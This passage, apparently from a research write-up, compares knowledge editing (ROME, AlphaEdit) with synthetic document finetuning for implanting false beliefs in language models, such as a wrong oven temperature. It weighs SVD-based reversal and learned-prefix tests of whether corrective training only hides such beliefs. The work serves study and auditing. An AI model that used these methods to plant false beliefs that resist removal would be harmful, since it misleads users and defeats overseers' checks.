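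| How deep the belief goes | Mostly direct answers | Also code, advice and estimates |
| What reversal requires without the original weights | The edited matrices, plus a list of the facts if other edits must survive | The true account, written out in corrective documents |
| Effect of unrelated training | Often weakens the edit, but rarely restores the truth | Little, judging from models trained on short false statements |
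| What reversal can cost | Other edits, and anything that shares the deleted directions | Further training, and possibly some general ability or skill in using the fact |

The fourth row relies on the experiments in which false capitals mostly survived training on other subjects. The amounts and kinds of later training differed from those in the editing studies, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

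None of these reversal studies includes a model trained by SDF. The AlphaEdit results suggest that deleting dominant directions would work poorly on such a model. AlphaEdit changes only about five matrices, but removing its edits takes hundreds or thousands of directions because the edits are so far down the list of singular values. An SDF belief can build up from small changes in many more matrices, and no single change has to be large enough to stand out. In the small numerical example, SDF would be closer to the edit that added 1 than to the one that added 9.

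Even if a rank-1 adapter implants the belief, someone without the original weights can find the adapter's single direction in each matrix only if that direction is among the largest in the merged matrix.

A researcher could check this with little work before trying any reversal. The researcher would implant the cake belief with a rank-1 adapter, merge the adapter, compute the SVD of each changed matrix, and compare the components with the adapter's direction, as Youssef and colleagues did for ROME. If no large component resembles the adapter, deleting the largest ones can't remove the belief cleanly. If some do, the researcher would then delete those and test both the oven temperature and the bakery's maintenance budget. The original model should go through the same deletions, because a damaged model may stop outputting 450°F for reasons unrelated to the belief.

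A developer can edit the fact back into a model with an SDF belief, since they know both the true and the false temperature. The edit would probably restore "350°F" as the answer to a direct question. But edits mostly fail to spread to a fact's consequences, so the model would likely keep the beliefs about dark crusts and hot ovens that it learned from the false documents.

The learned prefix may be the most useful of these methods for SDF, though more as a test than as a remedy. It makes no assumption about where in the weights the change is. A researcher could adapt the held-out facts test by training a prefix to restore the truth about half of a set of implanted falsehoods, then asking the model about the other half. Some of the falsehoods should concern events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model never learned the truth about those events, so its correct answers about them would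 show how much of the prefix's success comes from good guessing.

Researchers can run the same test in reverse after corrective training, by training a prefix to bring back some of the former falsehoods. If the corrected model then gives the held-out falsehoods much more often than a clean control with a prefix trained on the same answers, the correction has hidden the false beliefs, much as an edit hides a true one.
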